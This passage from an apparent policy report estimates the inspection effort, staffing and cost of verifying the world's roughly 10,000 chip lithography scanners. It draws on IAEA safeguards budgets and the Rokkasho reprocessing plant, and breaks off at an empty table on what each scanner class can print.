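In practice, voluntary contributions can pay for some verification. For "other verification activities", which include monitoring under the Iran deal and readiness to return to North Korea, the 2026 budget has €3.2 million from regular funds and €5 million still to be raised. These tasks, the most politically contested, therefore depend on voluntary contributions for about three-fifths of their money. Such contributions are a poor way to fund inspections that must continue every month for decades.

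The tight budget also constrains the number of visits. The IAEA has been redesigning its inspection plans country by country, and by mid-2025 it had applied the latest method to 45 states. For almost all of them, the expected number of field activities stayed the same or fell, and a few needed a limited increase. The agency said this was consistent with the need to stay within the department's existing resources. The budget may not have decided the outcome, because the method also concentrates effort on the shortest routes to a bomb, but the plans had to fit within it.

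The worldwide totals are in line with this. The IAEA carried out more than 3,000 activities at just over 1,300 sites in 2023, or about 2.3 per site, and nearly 3,000 at more than 1,400 sites in 2025, or about 2.1 per site. The decline may be smaller than it looks, because the published numbers are rounded and Iran accounts for part of the drop. Field days grew only slightly between 2018 and 2023, from about 13,600 to just over 14,000.

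### Has a tight budget made the IAEA more efficient?

Supporters of flat budgets can point to savings. The IAEA abolished 47 posts over its last two biennial budgets and planned to remove another 17.5 support posts in 2026–2027, to make room for new posts where demand had grown. Software now helps inspectors search surveillance images at seven Canadian facilities, and the agency says this substantially reduces the time the task takes. Under the country-by-country plans, inspectors must also justify each visit by the risk it covers. With a generous budget, the agency might have kept its old routines for longer.

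The IAEA reached safeguards conclusions for 179 of 190 states in 2025, up from 175 a year earlier, but the increase came from four states replacing an outdated form of agreement, not from cheaper inspections. For 2026–2027 the agency found €4.4 million in savings across all its work, less than a tenth of the €51 million it lost when members refused the price adjustment.

Improving efficiency often requires money up front, too. The regular budget for 2026 includes €1 million for long-term investment in safeguards, while €11.1 million of planned investment is unfunded. In Canada, the IAEA is installing more equipment at reactors and at the stores that hold their used fuel. By mid-2025 it had finished installing the cameras at one site and was still discussing costs and funding for others.

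## How many scanners are there, and what would inspecting them all take?

Chip factories worldwide have roughly 10,000 lithography scanners at perhaps 300 sites. Inspecting every site as closely as the IAEA inspects a commercial enrichment plant would take about 30,000 person-days a year, around four times the IAEA's inspection effort in all countries combined. No one seems to have published an estimate of what inspecting the scanners would take, so the effort and cost figures below are new calculations, and several of their inputs are assumptions.

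### ASML's machines

ASML, the largest scanner maker, had more than 5,000 machines in fabs at the end of 2022, according to *Revitalization through refurbishment* (Powers, 2023), an article on the company's website. Powers also reports that chipmakers still use about 95 percent of the lithography systems ASML sold in the previous 30 years. The two figures are consistent. If 5,000 machines are the surviving 95 percent, ASML sold about 5,300 in those years, or an average of 175 a year, which is plausible for a company whose annual sales had grown to 309 systems in 2021 and 345 in 2022.

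Later sales bring the count up to date.

| Year | EUV | Immersion | Legacy | All scanners sold | Of which new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 53 | 125 | 271 | 449 | 421 |
| 2024 | 44 | 129 | 245 | 418 | 380 |
| 2025 | 48 | 131 | 148 | 327 | 300 |
| Total | 145 | 385 | 664 | 1,194 | 1,101 |

The split by type for 2023 and 2024 comes from ASML's investor slides (2025). For 2025, ASML (2026) reported 48 EUV and 279 DUV systems, 47 percent of them immersion machines. The numbers of new machines come from the company's results releases, ASML for 2023 and ASML (2026) for 2024 and 2025.

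Only new machines add to the fleet, because refurbished scanners were probably already among the 5,000. Adding the 1,101 new machines gives about 6,100 ASML scanners at the end of 2025. If the 95 percent survival rate still holds, retirements would remove perhaps 20 a year, which is well within the uncertainty in "more than 5,000".

ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 gives a total of 535 systems sold, but 208 of them are machines that measure and inspect wafers. Counting all 535 as scanners would overstate the year's scanner sales by more than 60 percent.

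Splitting the fleet by class requires assumptions about sales before 2023. ASML shipped its first EUV system for high-volume manufacturing in 2018. If 15 machines were in fabs and laboratories before 2017, and yearly sales rose evenly from 10 in 2017 to 53 in 2023, there would have been about 180 EUV scanners in place by the end of 2022 and about 330 by the end of 2025. Immersion scanners entered production in the mid-2000s. If ASML sold an average of 70 a year from 2006 to 2022, its immersion fleet is now about 1,600. An average of 60 a year would give 1,400, and 90 a year would give 1,900.

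The remaining 4,200 or so are legacy scanners. About 1,800 of them belong to one family, the PAS 5500, which ASML introduced in the early 1990s. ASML redesigns obsolete electronics for these machines and plans to keep them running until at least 2035, so an agency could not expect the old scanners to go out of use on their own.

### Nikon, Canon and the Chinese makers

The Japanese companies Nikon and Canon made most of the other scanners, and Chinese firms made a small number. How many they made is the weakest part of the count. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* gives ASML about 83 percent of the lithography market. If that were its share of machines, the world total would be about 7,350. The real total is probably higher, because the 83 percent is probably a share of revenue, and Nikon and Canon sell mainly cheaper legacy machines. They also competed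 much more strongly when chipmakers bought many of the machines that still run in older fabs.

A reasonable central assumption is that ASML made 60 percent of the scanners now in use, which gives a world total of about 10,200. A 50 percent share would give 12,200. There is better evidence for immersion scanners. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, puts ASML's share of immersion shipments at 90 percent, which implies about 200 machines from other makers.

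| Class | ASML | Other makers | World, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | 330 | 0 | 330 |
| Immersion DUV | 1,600 | 200 | 1,800 |
| Legacy | 4,200 | 3,900 | 8,100 |
| Total | 6,100 | 4,100 | 10,200 |

The calculations below use a round figure of 10,000 scanners, with low and high cases of 7,400 and 12,200. The analysis firm TechInsights sells better numbers in *Substrate Processing Equipment Installed Base* (2025), a yearly count of chip-making machines in service that includes lithography. A compute agency could buy it for a tiny fraction of its budget, and should do so before hiring anyone.

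A register would also need a careful definition of what belongs on it. A rule that covered only scanners would miss a machine Canon now sells, which presses the pattern into the wafer mechanically, without projecting light. Tom's Hardware reports that the first commercial unit went to the Texas Institute for Electronics in September 2024, and that no major foundry has committed to the technology for large-scale production of logic chips.

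### Where the scanners are

Fab counts depend on whether "fab" means a building, a production line or a whole campus. SEMI, the chip-equipment industry's trade association, sells a forecast that tracks individual fabs and lists production lines as well as whole facilities. The useful unit for inspectors is a site with one gate and one access agreement, even if it contains several fabs. The estimates here assume 300 such sites, or about 33 scanners each. With the same total number of scanners, an average of 50 per site would mean 200 sites, and an average of 17 would mean 600.

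A rough calculation shows how widely sites can differ from the average. According to the American Enterprise Institute, a modern 7-nanometre logic chip passes through more than 80 lithography steps, so a campus that starts 150,000 such wafers a month needs at least 12 million exposures a month. A scanner that exposes 250 wafers an hour for 20 hours a day makes 150,000 exposures a month. The campus therefore needs at least 80 scanners, or about 100 if the machines are slower and it keeps some spare capacity. An older fab that starts 30,000 wafers a month, with 30 steps on machines that expose 80 wafers an hour, needs about 19.

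The table uses those results to distribute the 10,000 scanners. The numbers of sites are assumptions.

| Kind of site | Sites | Scanners per site | Scanners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has EUV scanners | 25 | 100 | 2,500 |
| Has immersion scanners but no EUV | 75 | 50 | 3,750 |
| Has only legacy scanners | 200 | about 19 | 3,750 |
| Total | 300 | about 33 | 10,000 |

EUV scanners are by far the most concentrated type. heise online's *Lithography systems*, on ASML's 2025 results, names five chipmakers that order from ASML according to long-term demand: TSMC, Intel, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. These five own nearly all the EUV scanners in production. If 330 machines were spread across 25 sites, each site would have about 13 on average, though the largest TSMC and Samsung sites must have far more. One buyer can also change the distribution quickly. Tom's Hardware describes an SK Hynix order for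 roughly 30 EUV systems over two years.

The newest kind, called High-NA, has wider optics that print finer detail. ASML had shipped eight of them by January 2026, and customers were running six. Tom's Hardware reports that one is at Intel's development fab in Hillsboro, Oregon, and another is at SK Hynix's M16 fab in Icheon, South Korea. Samsung received its first production model in October 2025. According to Intel, one machine weighs 150 tonnes, arrives in 250 crates and takes 250 engineers six months to assemble. An agency could track these machines from press reports alone.

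China has no EUV scanners from ASML, because export controls have blocked their sale since 2019, but it has a large share of the immersion fleet. The American Enterprise Institute puts that fleet at several hundred machines and estimates that Chinese companies bought about 90 of the 129 immersion scanners ASML sold in 2024. For 2025, Tom's Hardware (2026) gives China 33 percent of ASML's sales, South Korea 25 percent, Taiwan 22 percent and the United States 12 percent. The article calls these shares of units, but they look like shares of value. EUV machines made up 48 percent of system revenue and none went to China, so Chinese customers bought about 63 percent by value of ASML's other systems, including measuring machines. The same calculation from ASML's accounts for 2024 gives about 67 percent, which makes the American Enterprise Institute's estimate credible.

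The EUV scanners are at a few companies, mainly in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, while a large share of the recent immersion scanners are in China. Any treaty that both sides accepted would need inspectors in China and in the countries with EUV scanners, and leaving out either would not save a compute agency much effort.

### How fast the fleet is growing

ASML sold 291 scanners in the first nine months of 2026. heise online's *Lithography systems* (2026) reports 67 new and 12 refurbished machines for the first quarter. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) reports 91 for the second quarter and 121 for the third, of which 17 were EUV scanners and 45 were immersion scanners.

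ASML aims to ship more than 60 EUV systems in 2026 and around 80 in 2027, according to a personal blog post, *ASML Plans 60 Plus EUV Systems in 2026 as Memory Expansion Accelerates* (2026). The blog is a weak source, but it is supported by a DutchNews article, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026), which reports that ASML had planned to raise its capacity by 30 percent in 2027 and possibly by another 30 percent in 2028. If those percentages apply to EUV, 60 machines in 2026 would become 78 in 2027 and about 100 in 2028, and the EUV fleet would grow from 330 to roughly 570 in three years. ASML now expects demand to exceed even the larger capacity and is considering further expansion.

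The whole fleet grows more slowly. ASML's 300 new machines in 2025 added about 5 percent to its installed base, and the world total probably rose at a similar rate. Production capacity can also rise without new machines. Tom's Hardware reports that the current EUV model began shipping in 2024 at 195 wafers an hour and customers can upgrade it to 230. The upgrade would raise output by 18 percent without changing the serial number, so an inspector would have to check the upgrade history as well as the nameplate.

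Powers estimates that ASML refurbishes and resells around 30 scanners in a typical year, most of them PAS machines. Customers also sell scanners themselves. After each sale, the machine should move from one entry in an agency's register to another, perhaps in a different country.

### Scaling up from an enrichment plant

The simplest calculation gives every site the 100 person-days a year of a large commercial enrichment plant:

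300 sites × 100 person-days = 30,000 person-days a year

The low and high figures for enrichment plants, 40 and 300, would give totals of 12,000 and 90,000. The method assigns the same inspection effort to a 19-scanner fab making chips for cars as to a plant that could produce bomb material. It probably overstates the work at small fabs and understates it at the largest campuses.

Scaling by the number of machines gives very different answers depending on what counts as a machine. Suppose a large enrichment plant contains 50,000 centrifuges. A hundred person-days of inspection a year is then about one minute per centrifuge, and 10,000 scanners would need only 20 person-days a year. That is absurdly low, because inspectors at an enrichment plant measure the uranium, not the centrifuges. If each of the eight units in the plant that Goldston and colleagues studied counts as a machine, the rate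 is 12.5 person-days per unit, and 10,000 scanners would need 125,000 person-days. That is too high, because a legacy scanner matters far less than an eighth of a giant enrichment plant.

A more realistic method separates the work that every site requires from the work that grows with its output. At an enrichment plant, the monthly visits and interim stock checks take about 54 person-days whatever the plant produces. The yearly stocktaking takes up to 50 more, and grows with the number of cylinders that pass through. Suppose the counterpart of a large enrichment plant is a fab site with 100 scanners. The growing part is then half a person-day per scanner, if the number of scanners stands in for output:

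300 × 54 + 10,000 × 0.5 = 16,200 + 5,000 = 21,200 person-days a year

This total is lower than 30,000 because small fabs no longer get the same stocktaking as a giant plant. It is also based on checking a random sample of scanners, as inspectors do with cylinders at an enrichment plant. That would be too little if even one missing scanner mattered.

### The effort model

The most useful formula therefore keeps the fixed and growing parts but sets the time per scanner from the fab checks themselves:

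person-days per year = sites × visits × inspectors × days on site + scanners × person-days per scanner check

The baseline assumes that two inspectors spend two days at every site each month. They could confirm that the scanners are in place, examine seals, compare some exposure logs with wafer purchases and walk part of the site. These visits take 48 person-days a year per site, close to what the IAEA's monthly routine takes at an enrichment plant.

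The baseline assumes one full check of each scanner a year, taking 1.5 person-days. Two inspectors would spend half a day at the machine, comparing its modules with the maker's record and watching a test exposure. One of them would then spend another half-day on the machine's logs and upgrade history. At an average site with 33 scanners, these checks add up to about 50 person-days, the same as a large enrichment plant's stocktaking. This match partly reflects the choice of 1.5 person-days, because the time per scanner could reasonably be anything from under an hour to several days.

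300 × 12 × 2 × 2 + 10,000 × 1.5 = 14,400 + 15,000 = 29,400 person-days a year

The result is within 2 percent of the simple per-site total, so 30,000 is a fair round number for the baseline. The formula leaves out travel, the search for secret fabs, design checks on new buildings and analysis at headquarters. The cost figures below include headquarters work and travel, because they are based on the IAEA's full budget.

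Applied to the three kinds of site, the formula gives these results:

| Kind of site | Person-days per site | Total | Share of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has EUV scanners | 198 | 4,950 | 17% |
| Has immersion scanners but no EUV | 123 | 9,225 | 31% |
| Has only legacy scanners | 76 | 15,225 | 52% |

About half the inspection effort would go to fabs that have no machines that can print advanced AI chips. The 25 sites that make the most advanced chips would take only a sixth of the effort, even though each would need about twice as much inspection time as a large enrichment plant.

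Just checking that every scanner is present would take 2,700 person-days a year at 300 sites, less than a tenth of the baseline, if each site took the 9 person-days a year that the IAEA spends on an ordinary power reactor.

### Inspectors and euros

The number of inspectors needed depends on how many person-days each one delivers a year. IAEA inspectors averaged 40 in the early 1990s, and at that rate the baseline would need about 740 inspectors. The IAEA now regularly sends out roughly 275 people. If they enter a facility on 50 to 60 percent of their field days, they average 25 to 31 person-days each, and a compute agency working at that rate would need between 960 and 1,150 inspectors. Fab inspectors might average more person-days, because many scanners are clustered in a few regions of East Asia and inspectors based there would travel less.

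The full cost of a person-day at the IAEA is between €20,400 and €24,500, depending on the same assumption about field days. At that rate, the baseline would cost €600 million to €720 million a year, or €60,000 to €72,000 per scanner.

| | IAEA safeguards, worldwide | Baseline for scanners |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | more than 1,400 | 300 |
| Person-days of inspection a year | 7,000–8,400 | 29,400 |
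| Average per site | 5–6 | 98 |
| Inspectors regularly in the field | about 275 | 740–1,150 |
| All inspection and support staff | about 870 | 2,300–3,600 |
| Yearly cost | €171 million | €600–720 million |

The staff total for scanners assumes about two other employees for each inspector in the field, as at the IAEA. Inspecting all the scanners would cost about four times the IAEA's verification budget, or one and a half times its whole operating budget.

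Most of the gap comes from the average effort per site. The IAEA spends about 100 person-days on a large enrichment plant but only five or six on the average site, because most sites hold little nuclear material or hold it in forms that are easy to count. If the compute agency spent that average on each of 300 fabs, it would need fewer than 2,000 person-days. The baseline instead treats every fab like an enrichment plant, and the IAEA has never had to inspect every nuclear site that intensively.

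The cost also depends on how much of the IAEA's support work the estimate includes. The baseline would cost €240 million to €290 million if the estimate counts only the inspection divisions, at €4,900 per field day, and this is a lower bound. If it also includes a share of the IAEA's central costs, at €15,600 per field day, the total would be €760 million to €920 million.

These sums are modest for the chip industry. The baseline would equal 7 to 9 percent of the €8.2 billion that ASML's customers paid it for servicing and upgrades in 2025. An ordinary EUV scanner costs €170 million to €200 million, according to heise online, so a year of worldwide inspection would cost about as much as three or four of them. But €600 million a year would look much larger to governments that have just refused the IAEA a 3.8 percent price adjustment.

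### Which assumption matters most

The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others at their baseline values.

| Assumption | Baseline | Low and high cases | Total person-days a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit effort per site | 48 person-days a year | 16 / 250 | 19,800 / 90,000 |
| Time per scanner check | 1.5 person-days | 0.1 / 3 | 15,400 / 44,400 |
| Number of sites | 300 | 200 / 600 | 24,600 / 43,800 |
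| Number of scanners | 10,000 | 7,400 / 12,200 | 25,500 / 32,700 |

The low case for visits is four short-notice inspections a year, each by two people for two days. The high case is one inspector at every site on every working day, similar to the intensity Iran accepted under the 2015 nuclear deal. At €20,400 to €24,500 a person-day, 90,000 person-days would cost €1.8 billion to €2.2 billion.

The total therefore depends far more on how often inspectors visit than on the number of scanners. Even if the assumption about Nikon's and Canon's machines is badly wrong, the total changes by little more than a tenth. The number of sites has a bigger effect, because each additional site requires its own monthly visits. An agency preparing a budget should establish that number first, paying particular attention to old fabs, which industry lists are most likely to classify inconsistently.

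Daily presence at every fab is unlikely, but governments might demand it at some. If one site in three had an inspector on every working day and the rest had monthly visits, the total would be:

100 × 250 + 200 × 48 + 10,000 × 1.5 = 49,600 person-days a year

Distrust would account for all of the extra 20,000 person-days. The United States and China might each insist on daily inspection of the other's fabs, so this case is at least as plausible as one in which all fabs are treated alike.

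Growth in the fleet would raise the total more gradually. If ASML sells 300 new scanners a year and makes 60 percent of the world's machines, about 500 new scanners are sold worldwide each year. Checking them would add 750 person-days, or 2.6 percent of the baseline, if they all went to existing sites. ASML expects worldwide demand to rise by an average of 780,000 wafer starts a month each year from 2025 to 2030. Meeting that growth entirely with large new fabs, each with a capacity of 50,000 wafers a month, would take about 16 fabs a year. If each fab had 50 scanners and monthly visits, the 16 would add about 2,000 person-days a year, or nearly 7 percent of the baseline.

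Many of the new fabs will be built on existing campuses, so the true rate is probably between those two. The baseline of 29,400 person-days would then grow to between 33,000 and 39,000 by the end of 2030.

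## What does the Rokkasho reprocessing plant show about inspecting the largest fabs?

Inspection effort at a very large plant can grow much more slowly than the plant's output. At Rokkasho this depended on the builders installing instruments during construction, and on the host country and the operator sharing the cost. For fabs, the estimates below suggest that resident inspectors become cheaper than monthly visits at around 60 scanners on one site.

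Rokkasho, a village in northern Japan, has a reprocessing plant as well as the enrichment plant described earlier. A reprocessing plant dissolves spent reactor fuel and separates out the plutonium and uranium for use in new fuel. Japan Nuclear Fuel, which owns the Rokkasho plant, designed it to handle 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) describes the plant as the largest challenge the IAEA had ever faced. Johnson had led the agency's Rokkasho project.

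A state can use separated plutonium in a weapon without enriching it, so the IAEA aims to detect the loss of one bomb's worth within a month. At Rokkasho, much of the plutonium moves as a liquid through pipes and tanks in sealed, radioactive cells, so inspectors can't count it or see most of it on camera.

### Eighty kilograms of uncertainty

Spent fuel is about 1 percent plutonium, so 800 tonnes contains about 8 tonnes. A 1 percent measurement error on that is 80 kilograms, and the IAEA treats 8 kilograms as enough for one bomb. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014) report in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* that Johnson has published the same calculation. The error may be slightly lower, because Japan Nuclear Fuel expects 3.2 tonnes of plutonium from 400 tonnes of fuel, or 0.8 percent. At that rate, the error on 800 tonnes of fuel would be 64 kilograms, enough for eight bombs.

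An inspector needs a gap much larger than the typical error before it counts as evidence of a theft. If the IAEA wants a 95 percent chance of noticing a loss and no more than a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the smallest loss it can reliably detect is:

3.29 × measurement error × plutonium processed = 3.29 × 0.01 × 8,000 kg = 263 kg

Kuperman and colleagues give 246 kilograms, which corresponds to a throughput of about 7.5 tonnes of plutonium a year. Both estimates amount to more than 30 bombs' worth. By the same statistics, the chance of noticing the loss of one bomb's worth over a year is only about 6 percent, barely above the false alarm rate.

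Weekly checks would lower the threshold to 5 kilograms by the same formula, because the plant would process only about 150 kilograms of plutonium in a week at full capacity. But this calculation leaves out errors in measuring the plutonium still inside the plant, and a full stocktaking takes about a week. A thief could also stay below the threshold by taking a little at a time. In 2003 Japan admitted that its older reprocessing plant at Tokai had measured 206 kilograms less plutonium over its lifetime than the records of incoming fuel implied. Japan later attributed all but 59 kilograms of the gap to waste and radioactive decay.

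### Instruments, a laboratory and inspectors

The IAEA therefore decided to watch the process as well as check the accounts. More than 50 measuring and monitoring systems and about 70 cameras track the material from the arrival of spent fuel to the plutonium store. Roughly every ten days, inspectors are to verify the plutonium inside the process from a small number of samples.

Those samples go to a laboratory on the site, so the IAEA does not have to ship them all to Austria. Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority says the IAEA and Japan have run the laboratory jointly since 2005, and Ehinger and Johnson also name the state as the IAEA's partner. Kuperman and colleagues instead say the IAEA shares it with the plant's operator, which they criticise because it creates a risk of tampering. The operator does, however, own the equipment that draws the samples, so the IAEA added a system that tracks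 each vial and confirms which tank it came from.

Even with all these instruments, Ehinger and Johnson consider trained inspectors inside the plant the most valuable resource. Two smaller plants show how much inspector presence the IAEA has thought necessary.

| Plant | Spent fuel a year | Plutonium a year | 1 percent error | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karlsruhe, Germany | 30 tonnes | 300 kg | 3 kg | On duty or on call around the clock |
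| Tokai, Japan | 100 tonnes | about 1,000 kg | 10 kg | One on each of three shifts, plus extra staff for monthly checks |
| Rokkasho, Japan | 800 tonnes | about 8,000 kg | 80 kg | Around the clock during operation, on the same pattern |

### What it takes and who paid

Keeping one inspector on site around the clock, in three eight-hour shifts, takes three person-days a day. Based on the pattern at Tokai, Rokkasho would need an estimated 600 person-days a year if it runs for 200 days. The estimate rises to about 1,200 if the IAEA keeps an inspector there all year, sends two extra people for a check every ten days and holds a 50-person-day stocktaking. The lower figure would be 7 to 9 percent of the IAEA's present inspection work, and the higher would be 14 to 17 percent. At the agency's full cost of €20,400 to €24,500 per person-day, 600 person-days would cost €12 million to €15 million a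 year and 1,200 would cost €24 million to €29 million.

The equipment estimate is rougher. At the prices assumed earlier for an enrichment plant, 50 monitors and 70 cameras would cost about €9 million. But many of Rokkasho's instruments had to be custom-built to work beside highly radioactive material, and at €1 million per monitor the total would be about €52 million. Neither total includes the laboratory. *Proliferation resistance design of a plutonium cycle*, an older American design study, estimated that the added equipment would cost less than 2 percent as much as the facilities, and that personnel costs would rise by less than 10 percent with the maximum international presence.

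The planning was expensive too. The IAEA set up a project office in 1991, and the team had around 35 members in its final stage, including experts whom governments lent for free. At the IAEA's present average staff cost, a team of that size would cost €5 million a year.

The IAEA, the Japanese government and Japan Nuclear Fuel shared the cost of the project. *Designing and Operating for Safeguards* (Johnson and Ehinger, 2010) concludes that the IAEA does not have the means to safeguard a large commercial reprocessing plant alone, and an earlier report by Johnson and Ehinger recommends that the operator carry the largest share. Japan also pays for its own inspectorate. The Nuclear Material Control Center, which inspects and analyses samples for the state, lists 160 staff, 30 of them qualified inspectors, and a budget of $30 million a year. The budget covers the whole country, but it is about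 as large as the highest estimate of what the IAEA would spend at Rokkasho.

### When the plant will start

In August 2024, Japan Nuclear Fuel set its current target of finishing the plant by the end of March 2027 (World Nuclear News, *Further delay to Japanese reprocessing and MOX plants*, 2024). The company has already postponed completion 27 times, and *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that the prefecture's governor says it "will definitely be delayed" again. Kansai Electric, a power company that plans to send spent fuel there, said in June 2026 that the target was unchanged. But on 7 September the regulator's review team was still asking for more explanation of the design and the plan for final inspections, so finishing by March looks optimistic.

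Even on the company's schedule, commercial reprocessing would start between October 2027 and March 2028 and reach 400 tonnes a year, half the design capacity, in the year starting April 2030 (International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026)). The IAEA began preparing for the plant in 1987. If instruments last eight years, any it installed in 2005 would have needed replacing twice before the first commercial fuel arrived. Rokkasho is therefore good evidence of what it costs to prepare for inspections, but much weaker evidence of what routine inspection will cost at full output.

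### Does effort grow with size?

Tokai handles more than three times as much fuel as Karlsruhe did, with about the same minimum inspector presence. If effort had grown in proportion to throughput, Rokkasho would need 24 inspectors a day, or 4,800 person-days in a 200-day operating year. That is more than half the IAEA's current worldwide total. The agency bought instruments instead, and accepted that it could no longer detect small losses through its accounts.

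Size also makes some work harder. Ehinger and Johnson recall that inspectors at Karlsruhe could easily learn their way around and judge the plant's state at a glance from paper charts, while in later plants they had to search digital databases. A megafab, one of the largest chip factories, with dozens of advanced scanners on one site, would be more like the later plants.

Under the effort model in the previous section, a site takes 48 person-days a year for monthly visits and 1.5 more for each scanner. Going from 50 scanners to 100 raises the total from 123 to 198 person-days, or 61 percent. Going from 100 to 200 raises it by 76 percent, because the fixed 48 days become a smaller share of the total. If inspectors must check every machine, effort at the largest sites will therefore grow almost in proportion to the number of scanners, and the savings from size will be much smaller than at Rokkasho.

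Scanners, however, have no equivalent of the 80 kilograms, because inspectors can count them exactly by serial number. Checking how a fab uses them is less certain. The campus described earlier starts 150,000 wafers a month. If it reported 1 percent of them as scrapped or used for tests, those 1,500 wafers would be enough for 90,000 large AI chips, at 60 per wafer. Baker's threshold for a serious violation was 10,000 chips. Inspectors could count the scrapped wafers, unlike plutonium stuck in a pipe, but only if the fab keeps them.

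### When resident inspectors become cheaper

A resident inspector lives near the fab and goes there on most working days. The comparison with monthly visits depends on three assumptions:

- A resident costs €300,000 a year, including salary, housing and cover for leave, and spends 200 days a year on site.
- A site needs at least two residents, because the full check of a scanner takes two people.
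- A visiting person-day costs €4,500. The IAEA's inspection divisions spend about twice that, but part of their money pays for evaluations that an agency would need anyway.

Two residents then cost €600,000 a year and supply 400 person-days. Visits cost the same when:

€4,500 × (48 + 1.5 × scanners) = €600,000

The answer is 57 scanners.

| Scanners on site | Person-days for visits and checks | Cost with visits | Cost with two residents |
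|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 77 | €344,000 | €600,000 |
| 50 | 123 | €554,000 | €600,000 |
| 100 | 198 | €891,000 | €600,000 |
| 200 | 348 | €1,566,000 | €600,000 |

The choice between resident and visiting inspectors depends most on the cost of a visiting day. At about €9,000, which is what the IAEA's inspection divisions spend, residents would be cheaper from about 12 scanners. If an agency based its inspectors in East Asia and cut the cost to €3,000, visits would remain cheaper up to about 100. Distance also affected the choice at Rokkasho, which Ehinger and Johnson say relies on unattended instruments partly because it is so remote. They add that a site closer to Vienna might have relied more on people.

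On the central assumptions, resident inspectors make sense at the 25 or so sites with EUV scanners. They would save only about €7 million a year in total, around 1 percent of the baseline cost of inspecting all the world's scanners. The better argument for them is that they would provide 400 person-days at a 100-scanner site, twice as many as visits would, for about two-thirds of the money. The main drawback is that inspectors who work beside the same hosts for years may stop asking awkward questions, so the agency would have to rotate them.

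Inspectors would not need to work night shifts at a fab, as they do at Rokkasho. Plutonium can be removed from a tank in minutes, but an inspector who arrives in the morning will still see that a scanner is missing. Covering three shifts every day would take six resident inspectors and €1.8 million a year, which would be less than the cost of visits only at fabs with more than 235 scanners.

### Designing inspection into new fabs

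Rokkasho was meant to have safeguards designed in from the start, but this was only partly done. The company gave the IAEA early drawings, but the agency did not yet know what it needed, and the company's contracts made changes difficult. During testing, the team found that metal sleeves around the measuring tubes in a key tank trapped air and made the readings wrong, so the operator had to cut them away at great cost. The IAEA also started its data system too late, and both sides had to change how they formatted and sent their records.

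From 1988 to 1992 an international forum of more than 50 specialists, known as LASCAR, advised the IAEA to share equipment with the state and, in some cases, the operator, to save money and space. But most of the shared systems had little protection against tampering, and adding it later raised their cost significantly. Ehinger and Johnson now recommend that each party have its own instruments wherever possible. In a fab, the agency could own the cameras, seals and position sensors, but exposure logs come from the scanner itself, so the agency would need proof that nobody had altered them.

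Several other practices from Rokkasho would suit a new fab:

- The builder can lay separate data lines for the inspectors, which Ehinger and Johnson describe as nearly impossible to add to a finished plant.
- The fab can keep its most sensitive drawings on site, in a store that both the agency and the government have sealed.
- The fab can declare its figures before it sees what the agency's instruments recorded, so that it can't adjust one to match the other.

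An agency could not repeat the whole exercise for every fab. If the industry opens 16 large fabs a year, a team of 35 for each would take 560 people, even if each project lasted only one year. The agency would need a standard package of instruments and a standard agreement, which is realistic for scanners because ASML makes most of them. Existing fabs would still need retrofits. At Tokai, engineers concluded that fitting an unattended sampling system into the finished plant would be too intrusive and expensive. Adding a position sensor to a scanner is much simpler.

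The larger difference is that fabs keep changing. At Rokkasho, inspectors checked the pipes in a random selection of cells just before the builders closed them for good, and recorded the layout with a laser scanner to spot later alterations. In a fab, the same laser survey would constantly pick up legitimate changes. New machines add about 5 percent a year to the world's stock of scanners, so a site with 100 would receive about five in an average year, and existing machines would also be upgraded or moved.

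Each of these changes may require someone to break a seal, check the work and fit a new seal. If a quarter of a site's scanners need this each year, and two inspectors make a one-day trip each time, the visits add half a person-day per scanner per year. Residents then become cheaper at 43 scanners instead of 57. They could also attend on the day the engineers are ready, so the fab would not have to delay the work or leave a scanner unsealed until the next monthly visit.

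## Which scanners and sites could be inspected less?

A compute agency could inspect legacy scanners far less than the others, which alone would remove about two-thirds of the baseline's 29,400 person-days a year. It could save much less time on immersion DUV scanners because, by the estimate below, nine of them could expose all the AI chips that the Chinese company Huawei wants to make in 2026.

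### How the IAEA grades its effort

The IAEA starts from the time a state would need to turn a material into the metal parts of a bomb. The times in the table come from the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary, and the deadlines come from the 2001 edition.

| Material | Time to make bomb parts | Deadline for detecting a theft |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
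| The same materials as pure compounds | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials inside spent fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium | 3–12 months | One year |

A state can shape metal it already has in less than a month, so the IAEA could learn of such a theft after the state had made the parts. The agency accepts longer deadlines in countries under integrated safeguards, the lighter regime for states where it has concluded that all nuclear material is in peaceful use. It has kept the standard deadline in Iran. On 30 July 2025, weeks after its inspectors had left the country, the IAEA (2025) sent Iran a letter reminding it of the agency's one-month goal for highly enriched uranium.

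The IAEA checks small amounts of nuclear material less. Under its model agreement, a state can ask to exempt up to one kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium combined (with the uranium's weight scaled down according to its enrichment), ten tonnes of natural uranium and twenty tonnes of depleted uranium. One kilogram of plutonium is an eighth of what the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. Ten tonnes of natural uranium is enough by the same standard, but a state would have to enrich it first. If an operator processes or stores exempt material together with safeguarded material, checks on the exempt material must resume. A plant that holds and processes no more than five effective kilograms, such as two tonnes of uranium enriched to 5 percent, can receive at most one routine inspection a year.

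States with little or no nuclear material can go further and sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends many of the usual procedures. There were more than 100 such states, according to an IAEA guide from 2016.

### What each class can print

The finest lines a scanner can print in one exposure depend on its light and its optics:

half-pitch ≈ 0.3 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Half-pitch is the width of one line in a pattern of equal lines and gaps. Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather. The factor of 0.3 is typical for demanding production, and its physical minimum is 0.25.

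| Scanner | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | Half-pitch in one exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
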